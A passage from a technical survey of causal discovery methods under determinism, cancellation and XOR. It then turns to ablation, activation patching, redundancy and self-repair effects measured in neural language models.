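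The guarantee for DGES requires the SMR assumption and Glymour's assumption that determinism is the only source of unfaithful independencies, which rules out cancellation and XOR. It also requires a noisy variable to have fewer than $m - 1$ causes in any minimal cluster of $m$ variables. Even under these conditions, the guarantee covers only arrows with a noisy variable on at least one end.

The condition on $m$ is stricter than it looks. Neither of the examples that Li and colleagues use to illustrate Glymour's two conditions satisfies it. In the first, $V_3 = V_1 + V_2$, and $V_4$ depends on $V_2$ and $V_3$. Substitution gives

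$$eV_2 + fV_3 = fV_1 + (e + f)V_2$$

so $V_1$ and $V_2$ explain $V_4$ just as well. In a cluster of two, a noisy variable would need fewer than one cause, so the guarantee never covers an effect of either variable. This excludes the deterministic chain.

Li and colleagues tested DGES on random graphs with as many arrows as variables. The linear models had 8 to 16 variables and the nonlinear ones 6 to 10, with ten random instances per setting. They scored only the arrows between deterministic and noisy variables. DGES and exact search generally beat both ordinary greedy search and Glymour's modification of the PC algorithm, and DGES's running time grew much more slowly than exact search's. The results are encouraging for the cases tested, but every cluster had at least three variables, so the simulations did not include the deterministic chain.

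In 4,194 drug trial records with 32 variables, DGES also found three clusters, all correct. One contained height, weight and BMI. Within that cluster, DGES drew arrows from weight to BMI and from weight to height, but none from height to BMI. The missing arrow does not mean that height is irrelevant to BMI, since BMI is defined as weight divided by height squared.

When a trained network's whole input is recorded, every other variable is a deterministic function of it. The input variables may also belong to clusters, if their values can be recovered from the activations. DGES's guarantee therefore covers little or nothing in such a network.

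### Testing variables in threes

Marx and colleagues propose 2-adjacency faithfulness, an assumption weak enough to allow XOR. Under ordinary adjacency faithfulness, two directly connected variables stay dependent whatever else one conditions on. The weaker version also allows a connection that is detectable only with a third variable, where each pair among the three is dependent given the remaining one, whatever else one conditions on. This third variable must come from the Markov blanket, which consists of a variable's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects.

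Their algorithm finds the Markov blanket of a chosen target:

1. Start with an empty set. Add any variable that depends on the target given the current set, or given the current set plus one more variable.
2. When there is nothing left to add, remove any variable that is independent of the target given the rest of the set.

In the XOR example, $X$ and $Y$ look independent until the algorithm adds $Z$ to the conditioning set. Marx and colleagues prove that the algorithm returns the correct Markov blanket under 2-adjacency faithfulness, the Markov condition and a further assumption about colliders.

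Other variables can sometimes reveal the edge directions that a Markov blanket leaves out. Marx and colleagues describe a case in which $Y$ is a noisy copy of "$X \oplus Z$ and $W$". $W$ depends on $Y$ but is independent of $X$ and of $Z$. $W$ becomes dependent on $X$ given $Y$ and $Z$, and on $Z$ given $Y$ and $X$. This pattern identifies $Y$ as the collider.

The assumption helps with some cancellations. When a direct effect cancels a route through two intermediates, tests on three variables show that an arrow has gone undetected, but not which one. In the three-variable cancellation, the algorithm puts $X_3$ in the Markov blanket of $X_1$ because the two are dependent given $X_2$. But a variable's blanket includes both its direct effects and the other causes of those effects, so membership does not rule out the PC algorithm's mistake of treating $X_3$ as another cause of $X_2$.

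The method fails under determinism because its result depends on the order in which it considers the variables. In the deterministic chain, if the algorithm considers $X$ first, it puts $X$ in the blanket of $Z$, and $Y$ then adds no information about $Z$. In the running network, the algorithm's blanket for $y$ consists of $u$ and whichever of $x$, $A$, $C$, $D$, $E$ and $F$ it tries first.

### Linear systems with deterministic relations

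Yang, Ghassami and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations*, get much stronger results by assuming that every relation is linear. They describe a system by its sources, the independent outside influences on it, and allow fewer sources than variables. A small example has three sources and four variables:

$$x_1 = s_1, \qquad x_2 = a x_1 + s_2, \qquad x_3 = s_3, \qquad x_4 = b x_1 + c x_2 + d x_3$$

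$x_4$ has no source of its own, so the other three variables fix it. Substitution gives

$$x_4 = (b + ac)s_1 + c s_2 + d s_3$$

If the sources are not normally distributed, independent component analysis can recover how much of each source every variable contains, up to the order and scale of the sources. Dividing the amount of $s_1$ in $x_4$ by the amount in $x_1$ gives the total effect of $x_1$ on $x_4$, which is $b + ac$. Similar divisions give $a$, $c$ and $d$, and subtracting $ac$ from the total effect leaves the direct effect $b$. In this example, the method therefore recovers both the arrows and their strengths.

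The algorithm breaks down if $b = -ac$, because $s_1$ then cancels out of $x_4$. It considers one variable a possible cause of another only if the first variable's sources are a proper subset of the second's. Both $x_1$ and $x_2$ contain $s_1$, which $x_4$ lacks, so neither qualifies as a cause of $x_4$. The algorithm therefore drops the arrows from $x_1$ and $x_2$ to $x_4$ and treats $s_2$ as an outside influence that reaches $x_2$ and $x_4$ separately. Yang and colleagues rule out this cancellation with their own version of the faithfulness assumption.

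They also assume that every direct effect contains some source that its cause lacks. A variable fixed by a single cause violates this assumption, and so does a densely connected network. Once every neuron in the first layer mixes all the inputs, no later neuron can contain a new source. The method might still suit small linear parts of a network with sparse connections.

In simulations with 5 to 10 variables, the algorithm recovered deterministic systems more accurately than existing linear methods, though its accuracy depended heavily on how well the sources were separated. Yang and colleagues also applied it to the daily returns of five stock indices.

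### Inferring direction from the shape of a function

Suppose there are only two variables, and each fixes the other. Conditional independence tests are useless here, but Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues (2010), in *Inferring deterministic causal relations*, found that the direction can leave a trace. They assume that nature picks the distribution of the cause and the function from cause to effect independently, so the cause is no more common where the function is steep. After rescaling both variables to lie between 0 and 1, they calculate

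$$C_{X \to Y} = \int_0^1 \log |f'(x)|\, p(x)\, dx$$

where $p$ is the density of $X$ and $f'$ is the slope of the function. A negative result means that $X$ causes $Y$, and a positive one means the reverse.

For example, let $X$ be uniform and $Y = X^2$. Then $C_{X \to Y} = \log 2 - 1 \approx -0.31$, which gives the right direction. Values of $Y$ bunch up near zero, where the square root is steepest. If $Y$ caused $X$, this match would have to be a coincidence.

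The method can't handle linear functions, for which $C_{X \to Y}$ is zero. Daniušis and colleagues tested it on 25 noise-free combinations of distribution and function, 100 times each. Most combinations gave the right direction every time or almost every time, but four gave the wrong direction every time, because values of the cause happened to be most common where the function was steepest. On 51 real pairs of variables, many of them noisy, the method was right 78 per cent of the time.

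The independence assumption is doubtful in a trained network, because training adjusts the functions to the data. In the extreme case, training might make a unit steepest where its inputs are most common, so that its outputs are spread evenly. Then $f' = p$, and $C_{X \to Y} = \int p \log p\, dx$, which is never negative, so the method gets the direction wrong unless the input is uniform. In any case, the wiring already gives the direction. The method also assumes that one variable causes the other, so it can never show that a component has no effect.

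### Scale, and what knowing the order saves

The largest graph in any of these experiments had 32 variables, fewer than the neurons in a single layer of even a tiny language model. Faster computers will not close this gap alone. Franquesa Monés, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery*, prove that any method based on independence tests needs at least

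$$2^s - s - 1$$

tests, where $s$ is the size of the largest group of variables that are all linked to one another by arrows whose directions the independencies leave open.

A transformer is close to the worst case. Its residual stream links every pair of attention and feed-forward blocks at the same position, and the independencies do not determine the direction of any link. The bound is about 17 million tests for 12 layers (24 blocks) and about $8 \times 10^{28}$ for 48 layers (96 blocks).

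If the order of the blocks is known, only one test per pair is needed, as Franquesa Monés and colleagues note, which comes to 276 tests for 24 blocks. Each test checks whether the later variable depends on the earlier one, given all the other variables that come before the later one. This would detect the direct arrow in the three-variable cancellation, and also XOR, because the test always conditions on the other input.

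Unfortunately, it also conditions on so much that a deterministic network has hardly any variation left. The obvious remedy is to put some back.

### Adding noise to activations

A researcher could add a small independent random number to every activation, let the later layers respond, and record the results. No component would then exactly fix another. In the running network, the equations for $A$ and $C$ would become

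$$A := 2x + \varepsilon N_A, \qquad C := -A + \varepsilon N_C$$

where $N_A$ and $N_C$ are independent noise terms and $\varepsilon$ sets their size.

The cancellation remains. $A + C$ now equals $\varepsilon N_C$, so the noise added to $A$ has no net effect on $y$ and is uncorrelated with it. But $A$ now varies among runs with the same $x$ and $C$, and in those runs $y$ rises by one for every unit increase in $A$. Noise therefore makes a cancelled effect detectable by conditioning on the other route.

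Noise also separates $D$ from $E$. The output $y$ depends on the larger of the two, and with noise each is larger about half the time, so $y$ sometimes responds to $D$ and sometimes to $E$. This works only because they are exactly tied. If $E$ were 3 and $D$ were 1, a little noise in $D$ would not change $y$. The effect of $F$ stays hidden for the same reason, since $F$ must exceed 2 to affect the output and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 will almost never raise it that far from 1.

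Larger noise would spread further through the network, but it would also push the network into states that it never enters normally. Smaller noise requires more recordings, as the earlier calculation for nearly deterministic relations showed. Repeating a single input many times reduces the number needed, because the rest of the input no longer varies, but the result applies only to that input. Noise alone also does not solve the problem with XOR, as Marx and colleagues' noisy version showed.

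Adding noise changes the components' equations, so it is an intervention, and the recordings no longer come from the original network. Anyone who can add noise could also set a component's activation to a chosen value, which is usually a more direct way to answer a question about that component.

Recent interpretability work tends to support intervening directly. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) argues that correlations between recorded components are not enough to explain a mechanism. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) includes a step called "causal head discovery", but it relies on ablation and activation patching instead of independence tests on recordings.

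| Method | What it recovers | Determinism | Cancellation | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact search for the sparsest graph | The graph, up to equivalence | Sometimes; ties on the deterministic chain | Fails with three variables; works for some longer routes | Finds the connection but not the collider |
| DGES | Arrows with a noisy variable on at least one end | Yes, if noisy variables have few enough causes in each cluster | No guarantee | No guarantee |
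| 2-adjacency faithfulness | Markov blankets | Fails on the deterministic chain | Detects some longer routes; cannot orient three variables | Yes |
| Linear models with deterministic relations | Arrows and their strengths | Yes, if every direct effect contains a source that its cause lacks | Fails | Does not apply |
| Information-geometric inference | Direction between two variables | Yes, if the function is invertible and not linear | Does not apply | Does not apply |
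| Adding noise | Nothing by itself; makes other tests usable | Removes it | Remains, but shows up given the other route | Remains, but shows up given the other input |

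## What removing one component can and cannot show

In a neural network, it is easy to run an input, run it again with one activation changed, and subtract one output from the other. Nothing else differs between the runs, so any difference beyond rounding error is an effect of the change. A doctor who gives a patient a drug can't observe how that patient would have done without it. Mueller notes that many theories of causation avoid such comparisons because they are hard to make in settings like clinical trials.

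Rerunning an input with one component flipped reveals XOR dependences that recordings can miss. When $Y = X \oplus Z$, recordings may show no dependence between $X$ and $Y$, but flipping $X$ on any single input flips $Y$. If an output is the parity of ten coin-flip neurons among 1,000 binary neurons, finding those ten from recordings would take an astronomical number of independence tests. An experimenter who picks one input and flips each neuron in turn finds all ten in 1,001 runs.

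Changing $X$ from 0 to 1 raises $Y$ on half the inputs and lowers it on the rest, so the experimenter has to look at the effect on each input before averaging.

### Testing the running network

In the running network, $A := 2x$, $C := -A$, $D$ and $E$ both equal $\max(0, x)$, $F := x$, and

$$y := A + C + \max(D, E) + \max(0, F - 2) + u$$

The table below shows how much $y$ changes when an experimenter replaces one component and lets everything downstream respond. Each cell gives the change when $x = +1$, then the change when $x = -1$. ($u$ is the same in both runs, so it drops out.)

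| Component | Replaced by zero | Replaced by its average | Replaced by its value at the other setting of $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| $C$ | +2, −2 | +2, −2 | +4, −4 |
| $D$ | 0, 0 | 0, +0.5 | 0, +1 |
| $E$ | 0, 0 | 0, +0.5 | 0, +1 |
| $F$ | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Replacing $A$ does not change the output because $C$ changes with it and cancels the effect. Removing $C$ changes the output substantially for every input. The mean absolute effect is 2, but the signed effects average to zero because positive and negative changes cancel.

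Removing $D$ by setting it to 0 does not change $y$ when $x = +1$, because $E$ still supplies the 1. It also changes nothing when $x = -1$, because $D$ is already 0. Setting $D$ to 1 when $x = -1$ raises $y$ by 1, an effect that removing $D$ does not reveal.

We can't learn anything about $F$ from any of the three replacements, because $F$ affects $y$ only when it exceeds 2. Setting $F$ to 5, far outside its natural range, raises $y$ by 3.

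The average signed change from zero-ablating each of the five components is therefore zero, even though every component has a working connection to the output.

### How a null result arises

These cases, plus two small additions, give six ways to get a null result.

| Source of the null | Example | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | $C$ offsets any change to $A$ | Holding $C$ fixed |
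| Redundancy | $E$ supplies the 1 when $D$ is gone | Removing $E$ as well |
| Averaging over signs | Removing $C$ gives +2 and −2 | Averaging the sizes of the effects |
| Badly chosen replacement value | $D$ set to 0 when it is already 0; $F$ set to anything up to 2 | Setting $D$ to 1, or $F$ to 5 |
| Insensitive output measure | Someone records only whether $y$ is at least 0, and removing $C$ changes that on one input in four | Recording $y$ itself |
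| True inertness | An extra component $G := x$ whose outgoing weight is exactly zero | Nothing |

Several sources can combine. The null for $D$ comes from redundancy on half the inputs and from the replacement value on the other half.

The claim that the network does not use a component is true without qualification only for $G$. The null result for $F$ is correct for the inputs tested, where $x$ is never more than 1, but if someone later runs the network with $x = 5$, $F$ will add 3 to the output. A component that matters only on rare inputs will give the same null result in any experiment that leaves those inputs out. Setting $F$ to 5 shows that the connection works, but it is no evidence that the network ever uses it, because ordinary inputs may never push $F$ that high.

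Removing a component can have a large effect on answers to one question and almost none on answers to another. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, studied five models that answer questions about images. They showed the models recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour the object was in the picture or what colour it usually is. In each model they selected a group of attention heads, 2.5 to 4.8 per cent of the total. Zeroing these heads switched 68 to 96 per cent of the answers about usual colours to the colour in the picture, but changed only 0.8 to 7.5 per cent of the answers about the picture itself. A researcher who had asked only about the picture might well have concluded that the heads were irrelevant.

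### Redundant causes

Mueller argues that ablating components one at a time will systematically miss redundant causes. In his example, from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. The rocks arrive together, and either alone would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if either rock is removed, so someone who tests one rock at a time would conclude that neither broke the bottle.

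This is overdetermination, in which several causes act at once and each is sufficient. $D$ and $E$ are related in this way. In preemption, one cause acts and keeps a backup from acting. For example, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle, and Billy's then passes through the space where the bottle was. Mueller's examples of preemption in language models are all forms of compensation, in which later components make up for the loss of an earlier one.

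He says that ablation will find the active cause in a case of preemption but not its backup. That is true only if the backup is incomplete. Suppose $E$ in the running network were $\max(0, x) - D$, so that it stays at 0 while $D$ works and rises to 1 when $D$ fails. Removing either $D$ or $E$ would then leave $y$ unchanged. If the backup had only 70 per cent of that strength, removing $D$ would lower $y$ by 0.3 when $x = +1$, so ablation would find $D$ but still miss $E$.

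Redundancy can also depend on the dataset. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms, another that detects political terms, and a third component that uses both to predict the names of countries. If the prompts contain many terms of both kinds, either detector may be enough, so removing one has little effect. Testing on prompts about rivers and mountains would show that the geographical detector matters.

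A search through thousands of components will miss a few, and Mueller argues that these misses may not be random. If networks store some kinds of information redundantly more often than others, a method that overlooks redundant components will give a skewed picture of what the network computes, as well as an incomplete one. This bias would make the misses harder to accept in exchange for speed.

### Dependence along a chain

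Mueller also argues that counterfactual dependence is not transitive. $A$ changes $C$, and $C$ changes $y$, but changing $A$ does not change $y$. The hiker who ducked under the boulder was an everyday example. $A$ can therefore have zero effect on the output even when every step between them has a strong effect, and a researcher who deletes $A$ from the diagram can no longer explain where $C$ gets its value.

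He cites conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that are enough to guarantee transitivity. For a chain from $P$ through $Q$ to $R$, they are:

- $P$ can bring about every value that $Q$ can take.
- Every path from $P$ to $R$ passes through $Q$.

Two earlier examples each violate one of these conditions. $A$ can set $C$ to any value, but it also has a direct path to $y$. In the clipped chain from $X$ through $M$ to $Y$, every path passes through $M$, but $X$ cannot raise $M$ enough to change $Y$.

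Mueller expects both conditions to fail in most neural networks, because many neurons jointly set each value and many routes bypass any given neuron. He makes an exception for a bottleneck such as the entire residual stream at the end of a layer. This exception seems too generous. Every route passes through the bottleneck, but a single neuron can move the residual stream in only a few directions, and changes in those directions may not affect later layers.

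### Removal and injection

Noising is a form of removal because it takes away an original activation, and denoising is a form of injection because it puts one back. Lietzow and colleagues describe patching as testing whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and ablation as testing whether it is necessary. $D$ is sufficient but not necessary to add 1 to the output, so only injection revealed its effect.

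Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, work out which structures noising and denoising each miss. They classify a component's incoming connections by how the component combines them. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate sums separate contributions. Noising starts with every input present and removes one. This shuts down an AND gate but leaves an OR gate working, so noising misses the OR gate's inputs. Denoising starts with every input absent and restores one. This switches on an OR gate but not an AND gate, so denoising misses the AND gate's inputs. Both techniques detect the inputs to an ADDER gate.

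Whether a researcher finds an OR gate or an AND gate depends on which input is treated as the original. If it is $x = +1$, $D$ and $E$ form an OR gate, because either can keep the output up. If it is $x = -1$, they form an AND gate, because the output stays down only while both are off. In the second case, noising detects them but denoising does not. Patching in both directions avoids the issue. For experiments without matched pairs of inputs, Mueller similarly recommends ablating components when they are active and injecting high activations when they are not.

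Neither direction helps with cancellation. Patching $A$ in either run changes $C$ by the opposite amount, and the output stays put.

Components that do well on one test may do worse on the other. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) varied how many times two symbols appeared in a prompt and measured how this shifted a language model's preference between two answer words. They scored sets of attention heads on removal (how much of the shift disappeared when they zeroed the heads) and on recovery (how closely patching the heads reproduced the shift), with 1 as a perfect score on each. For one ordering of the symbols, the 12 heads their method chose scored 0.655 on removal and 0.759 on recovery. The 12 heads chosen by another method scored higher on removal (0.704) but lower on recovery (0.648). They also point out that a removal effect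 may only reflect disruption, and that patching may reveal an influence that other components hide after an ablation.

### Redundancy in trained models

In 2024 Mueller conceded that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Researchers had found preemption and plenty of evidence of general redundancy, such as models that still work after losing many of their weights. But he thought that when several components produce the same effect, their contributions usually add up. In that case, removing any one of them has a measurable effect, and ablation can find them all.

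The most direct evidence since then comes from Chen and colleagues, who studied GPT-2 Small on a task in which two people are named, one of them gives something away, and the model has to name the recipient. They labelled a connection as part of an OR gate if they found it by denoising but not by noising. They then removed one or two connections into the same component, 30 times for each component. For AND gates, removing one connection did about as much damage as removing two. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more. Removing one connection from an OR gate barely changed the output.

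The OR result follows partly from the definition, because noising is a way of removing a connection and OR connections are those the noising search missed. Additive connections can also be mislabeled as OR if the denoising search keeps many more connections than the noising search, so the researchers kept a similar number of connections in each.

Two other findings are harder to dismiss. The inputs to an OR gate almost always came from components that earlier research had assigned the same function, which the definition does not require. On three tasks, removing a circuit found with both techniques also did more damage than removing an equally large circuit found by noising alone, as one would expect if noising alone had missed working substitutes.

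Redundancy also makes circuits harder to reproduce. A search that removes connections one by one, without putting them back, will drop whichever of two redundant connections it tries first and keep the other. Chen and colleagues repeated one search method from different random starting points. Pairs of 5,000-connection circuits differed on about 510 more connections when the search used noising alone than when it used both techniques.

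*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a duplicate that removal does detect. The study trained small models on Python code with most weights forced to zero. In one model, two successive attention layers wrote closely matching values to the same channel of the residual stream, as part of a mechanism for counting brackets. Zeroing the later layer's contribution raised the model's error by 0.004 nats per token, while replacing it with a rescaled copy of the earlier contribution raised the error by only 0.0007. The later layer therefore added little new information, but the network depended on the extra signal strength. This fits Mueller's expectation that the contributions of duplicates usually add up.

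In larger models, testing heads individually can be uninformative even when no effect is exactly zero. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that ablating single heads revealed no specialised head that carried the information, so its method ablates many at once. Together, these studies make approximate redundancy in trained models quite likely, but none demonstrates exact redundancy, where each component is fully sufficient and removing one changes nothing.

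### Choosing the replacement value

How much the choice of ablation matters is clearest from a circuit that many researchers have studied. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined the published circuit for the task of naming the recipient. Its discoverers had replaced everything outside the circuit with averages and found that the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's preference for the right name. The score changed with nearly every detail of the test:

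- Replacing individual connections, instead of whole components, raised it.
- Using activations from another prompt, instead of averages, lowered it.
- Ablating at every word position, instead of only those outside the circuit, lowered it.
- Taking the averages over a larger set of prompts raised it.

The version of the procedure that best matched the discoverers' claims about the circuit gave a median score above 100 per cent. A score of 100 per cent means that removing everything outside the circuit had no measured effect, so the same components can look irrelevant under one procedure and relevant under another.

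In the running network, replacing the component $A$ everywhere does not change $y$. Replacing its value only on the connection to the sum for $y$, so that $C$ still receives the original value, changes $y$ by −2 when $x = +1$ and by +2 when $x = -1$.

Miller and colleagues also tested a tiny transformer that a program had compiled from written instructions, so they knew it was correct. At each position in a text, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection carries only the position of each character. Replacing its activation with one from another text changes nothing, because positions are numbered the same way in every text. Replacing it with zero destroys the position information. The connection is therefore necessary for the computation, although it is irrelevant to how the output varies between texts. When the researchers defined the correct circuit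 using the same kind of replacement as the search, all three search methods they tried recovered it perfectly.

Patching between matched prompts can also miss part of a mechanism. In one of Gao and colleagues' tasks, the model has to copy a variable name to the end of the prompt. The name differs from pair to pair, but both prompts in a pair share it, so patching within a pair replaces the name with itself and misses the copying part of the mechanism. Gao and colleagues instead used averages over all the training text and found that this gave more complete circuits.

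Replacing a component with its average can give it a value it never takes. $D$, for example, is always 0 or 1, but its average is 0.5. Mueller mentions a pair of neurons whose joint activations lie on a circle, where the average is the empty centre. Gao and colleagues reply that unnatural values should usually harm performance, which would make a component look more important than it is. That is a reasonable defence against false alarms, but it doesn't make a null result from an average stronger. If $y$ responded to $D$ only above 0.6, replacing $D$ with 0.5 would never have an effect, while injecting its natural value of 1 when $x = -1$ still would.

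Causal scrubbing, a procedure introduced in 2022, includes a stricter test, under which a component counts as irrelevant only if its value can be replaced with any value it takes on the training data without harm. Gao and colleagues found this test much harder to pass than one that replaces the value with its average, and their circuits do not fully pass it. The test would detect $D$ and $E$, but not $A$ or $F$.

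### Small effects and thresholds

Whether removing a component has a detectable effect can depend on the output measure. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes ablating attention heads that seemed to help language models distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words. In a 410-million-parameter model, the ablation slightly reduced average performance across layers but had no reliable effect on the best-performing layer. In a 14-million-parameter model, the effect was reliable on every measure. The paper suggests that heads in the larger model may have overlapping functions.

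Counting changed answers is a particularly insensitive measure. Suppose the right answer leads its rival by 3 logits, and four heads each contribute 1 to that lead. Removing any one of them leaves a lead of 2, so the answer stays the same and the count records no effect. Removing all four reverses the answer. Measuring the change in the lead after each single removal would have shown each head's contribution.

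A circuit can also score well on average while badly overshooting on some prompts and undershooting on others. For the circuit that names the recipient, Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of per cent.

Mueller's puzzles about rocks and bottles can also arise when effects come in degrees, as a neuron's do. A partly redundant neuron should still show a small effect, and Mueller agrees that degrees make partial causes easier to handle. But he points out that researchers usually choose a threshold and discard every component whose effect falls below it, which again produces a list of causes and non-causes.

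He gives the example of two neurons that feed a component whose response levels off. To put numbers on it, let

$$B = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_1 + a_2 - 4)}}$$

with $a_1 = a_2 = 8$. With both neurons active, $B$ is almost exactly 1. Removing either lowers it by 0.018, and removing both lowers it by 0.982. A threshold of 0.05 discards both neurons, although together they account for nearly all of $B$.

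A threshold on effect size can exclude real causes even when no component is redundant. If 100 components each add 0.01 to the output, a threshold of 0.02 excludes all of them and leaves their combined contribution of 1 unexplained. The same threshold excludes a component that changes the output by 5 on only one prompt in a thousand, because its average effect is 0.005.

In a clinical trial, variation between patients hides small effects. A deterministic network rerun on the same input has no such variation, so an effect of 0.018 is as real as one of 0.982. Researchers still need thresholds, because a diagram that kept every tiny effect would be unreadable. But a component below the threshold still has a small measured effect, so "no change above 0.02 on these 500 prompts" describes it more accurately than "no effect".

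## Compensation measured in language models

Since 2022, researchers have found many cases in which later components of a trained language model compensate for the loss of an earlier one. This compensation, also called self-repair, is usually partial, and researchers disagree about what causes it.

### Backup heads and negative heads

The earliest well-known case comes from GPT-2 Small, on the task of naming the recipient of a gift. Wang and colleagues mapped the circuit for this task in 2022 and found attention heads, which they called name movers, that copy the right name to the output. When they replaced the name movers' outputs with averages, later heads called "backup name movers" contributed more to the right answer, and later "negative name movers", which lower the right name's score, lowered it less. Both changes made the name movers look less important than they were.

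McDougall and colleagues later found that one of the negative heads suppresses whatever word the model is currently predicting, so it has less to suppress once the name movers are removed.

The backup heads may not be a special kind of component. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, report that on more general text these heads sometimes copy names without any ablation. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally take as input, the backup heads also began copying names. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal and that the name movers, which come earlier, usually remove it.

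### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and tracked the logit of the model's top answer.

One experiment compared each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect was estimated by converting the layer's output into logits, with the final normalisation held fixed. The total effect was measured by ablating the layer, that is, replacing its output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, ablation did less damage than losing the direct contribution alone would do, although it should do at least as much because it can also disrupt later layers.

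To find out why, they recalculated the direct effect of every later layer after each ablation. The compensatory effect of ablating layer $k$ is the sum of the changes:

$$\mathrm{CE}_k = \sum_{l \text{ downstream of } k} \left( \mathrm{DE}_l^{\text{after ablating } k} - \mathrm{DE}_l \right)$$

Suppose a layer contributes 2 logits to the answer. Removing it raises a later attention layer's contribution from $+0.5$ to $+1.3$ and a later feed-forward layer's contribution from $-0.8$ to $-0.2$. The compensatory effect is $0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4$, so the answer's logit falls by only 0.6.

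These invented numbers follow the pattern McGrath and colleagues found. When they ablated the attention in layer 18, the attention in layer 20 contributed more, while most other attention layers barely changed. Late feed-forward layers that had been lowering the preferred answer's score lowered it less. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logits. They named the later attention layer's increased contribution the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

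In the same study, the direct effect accounted for 92 per cent of the variance in the compensation at layer 23 of 32. This figure measures how well the direct effect predicted the compensation, not how much of that effect it offset. At every layer past the thirteenth, each extra logit of direct effect brought less than one extra logit of compensation, so ablation still reduced the answer's score on average.

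Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2's backup heads exist because of dropout. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training might sometimes damage components by accident and so reward robustness, but they did not test this.

They also give two toy models of how an ablation can have no effect. In both, $x = u$ in the intact network and the output is $y = x + f(x, u)$:

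$$\text{Erasure:}\quad f = -x \qquad\qquad \text{Self-repair:}\quad f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Setting $x$ to zero leaves $y$ unchanged in both cases. With erasure, $y$ is always 0 because $f$ cancels the effect of $x$, while with self-repair, $y$ is always $u$ because $f$ supplies the value when $x$ does not. In Chinchilla, the late feed-forward layers looked more like erasure and the later attention layer more like self-repair. But these results are for whole layers, and a single layer can contain components of both kinds.

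### Single heads on ordinary text

Ablating an entire layer is drastic, and prompts about facts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore removed one attention head at a time while the model processed ordinary text. Their main experiment used Pythia-1B, a small open model, on a million tokens from its own training data. For each token they calculated

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

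where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the score of the correct next token and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. With normalisation held fixed, this is the compensatory effect that McGrath and colleagues defined.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many later-layer heads across several model families. The repair was incomplete, since removing these heads still lowered the score on average. It also varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Later components restored almost nothing on some tokens and more than the head had contributed on others, where removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

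The case closest to complete compensation was a head in Pythia-410M with a substantial direct effect. When Rushing and Nanda ablated it, the result on a token had no clear relation to the size of the head's direct effect on that token. They suggest that the model may compensate almost fully for the loss of this head. But they picked the head by hand as an illustration, and the effects of ablation scattered above and below zero, which is different from having no effect on each token.

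Rushing and Nanda informally observe that compensation does not seem to occur for heads that attend to the previous token or for heads that continue a repeated sequence.

#### Normalisation

Some of this compensation comes from the final normalisation step, because removing a head usually shrinks its divisor. Let $S$ be the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it. For a head with nothing downstream except normalisation,

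$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit then changes by $0.3 - 0.51 = -0.21$ instead of $-0.5$, so a 2 per cent change in the divisor hides more than half of the head's contribution.

The choice of ablation affects how often the divisor shrinks. Rushing and Nanda tested one last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the 2 per cent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on 91 per cent of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, on 99 per cent when they replaced it with its average, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero. Zeroing another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct token's score, even though the head had been adding to that score.

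Researchers estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, on average, across many layers. They counted values below zero as 0 per cent and values above 100 as 100, and they advise treating the figure as a rough indication. An experimenter can remove this kind of compensation by freezing the normalisation divisor.

#### Neurons that stop opposing

Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the compensation to individual neurons, through an effect they call anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron, responding to the head, subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

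A few neurons often accounted for much of the compensation. In the last layer of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, which has 11,008 neurons, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. But the neurons involved changed from prompt to prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined. A researcher who identifies the compensating neurons on one set of prompts may therefore miss those that compensate on another.

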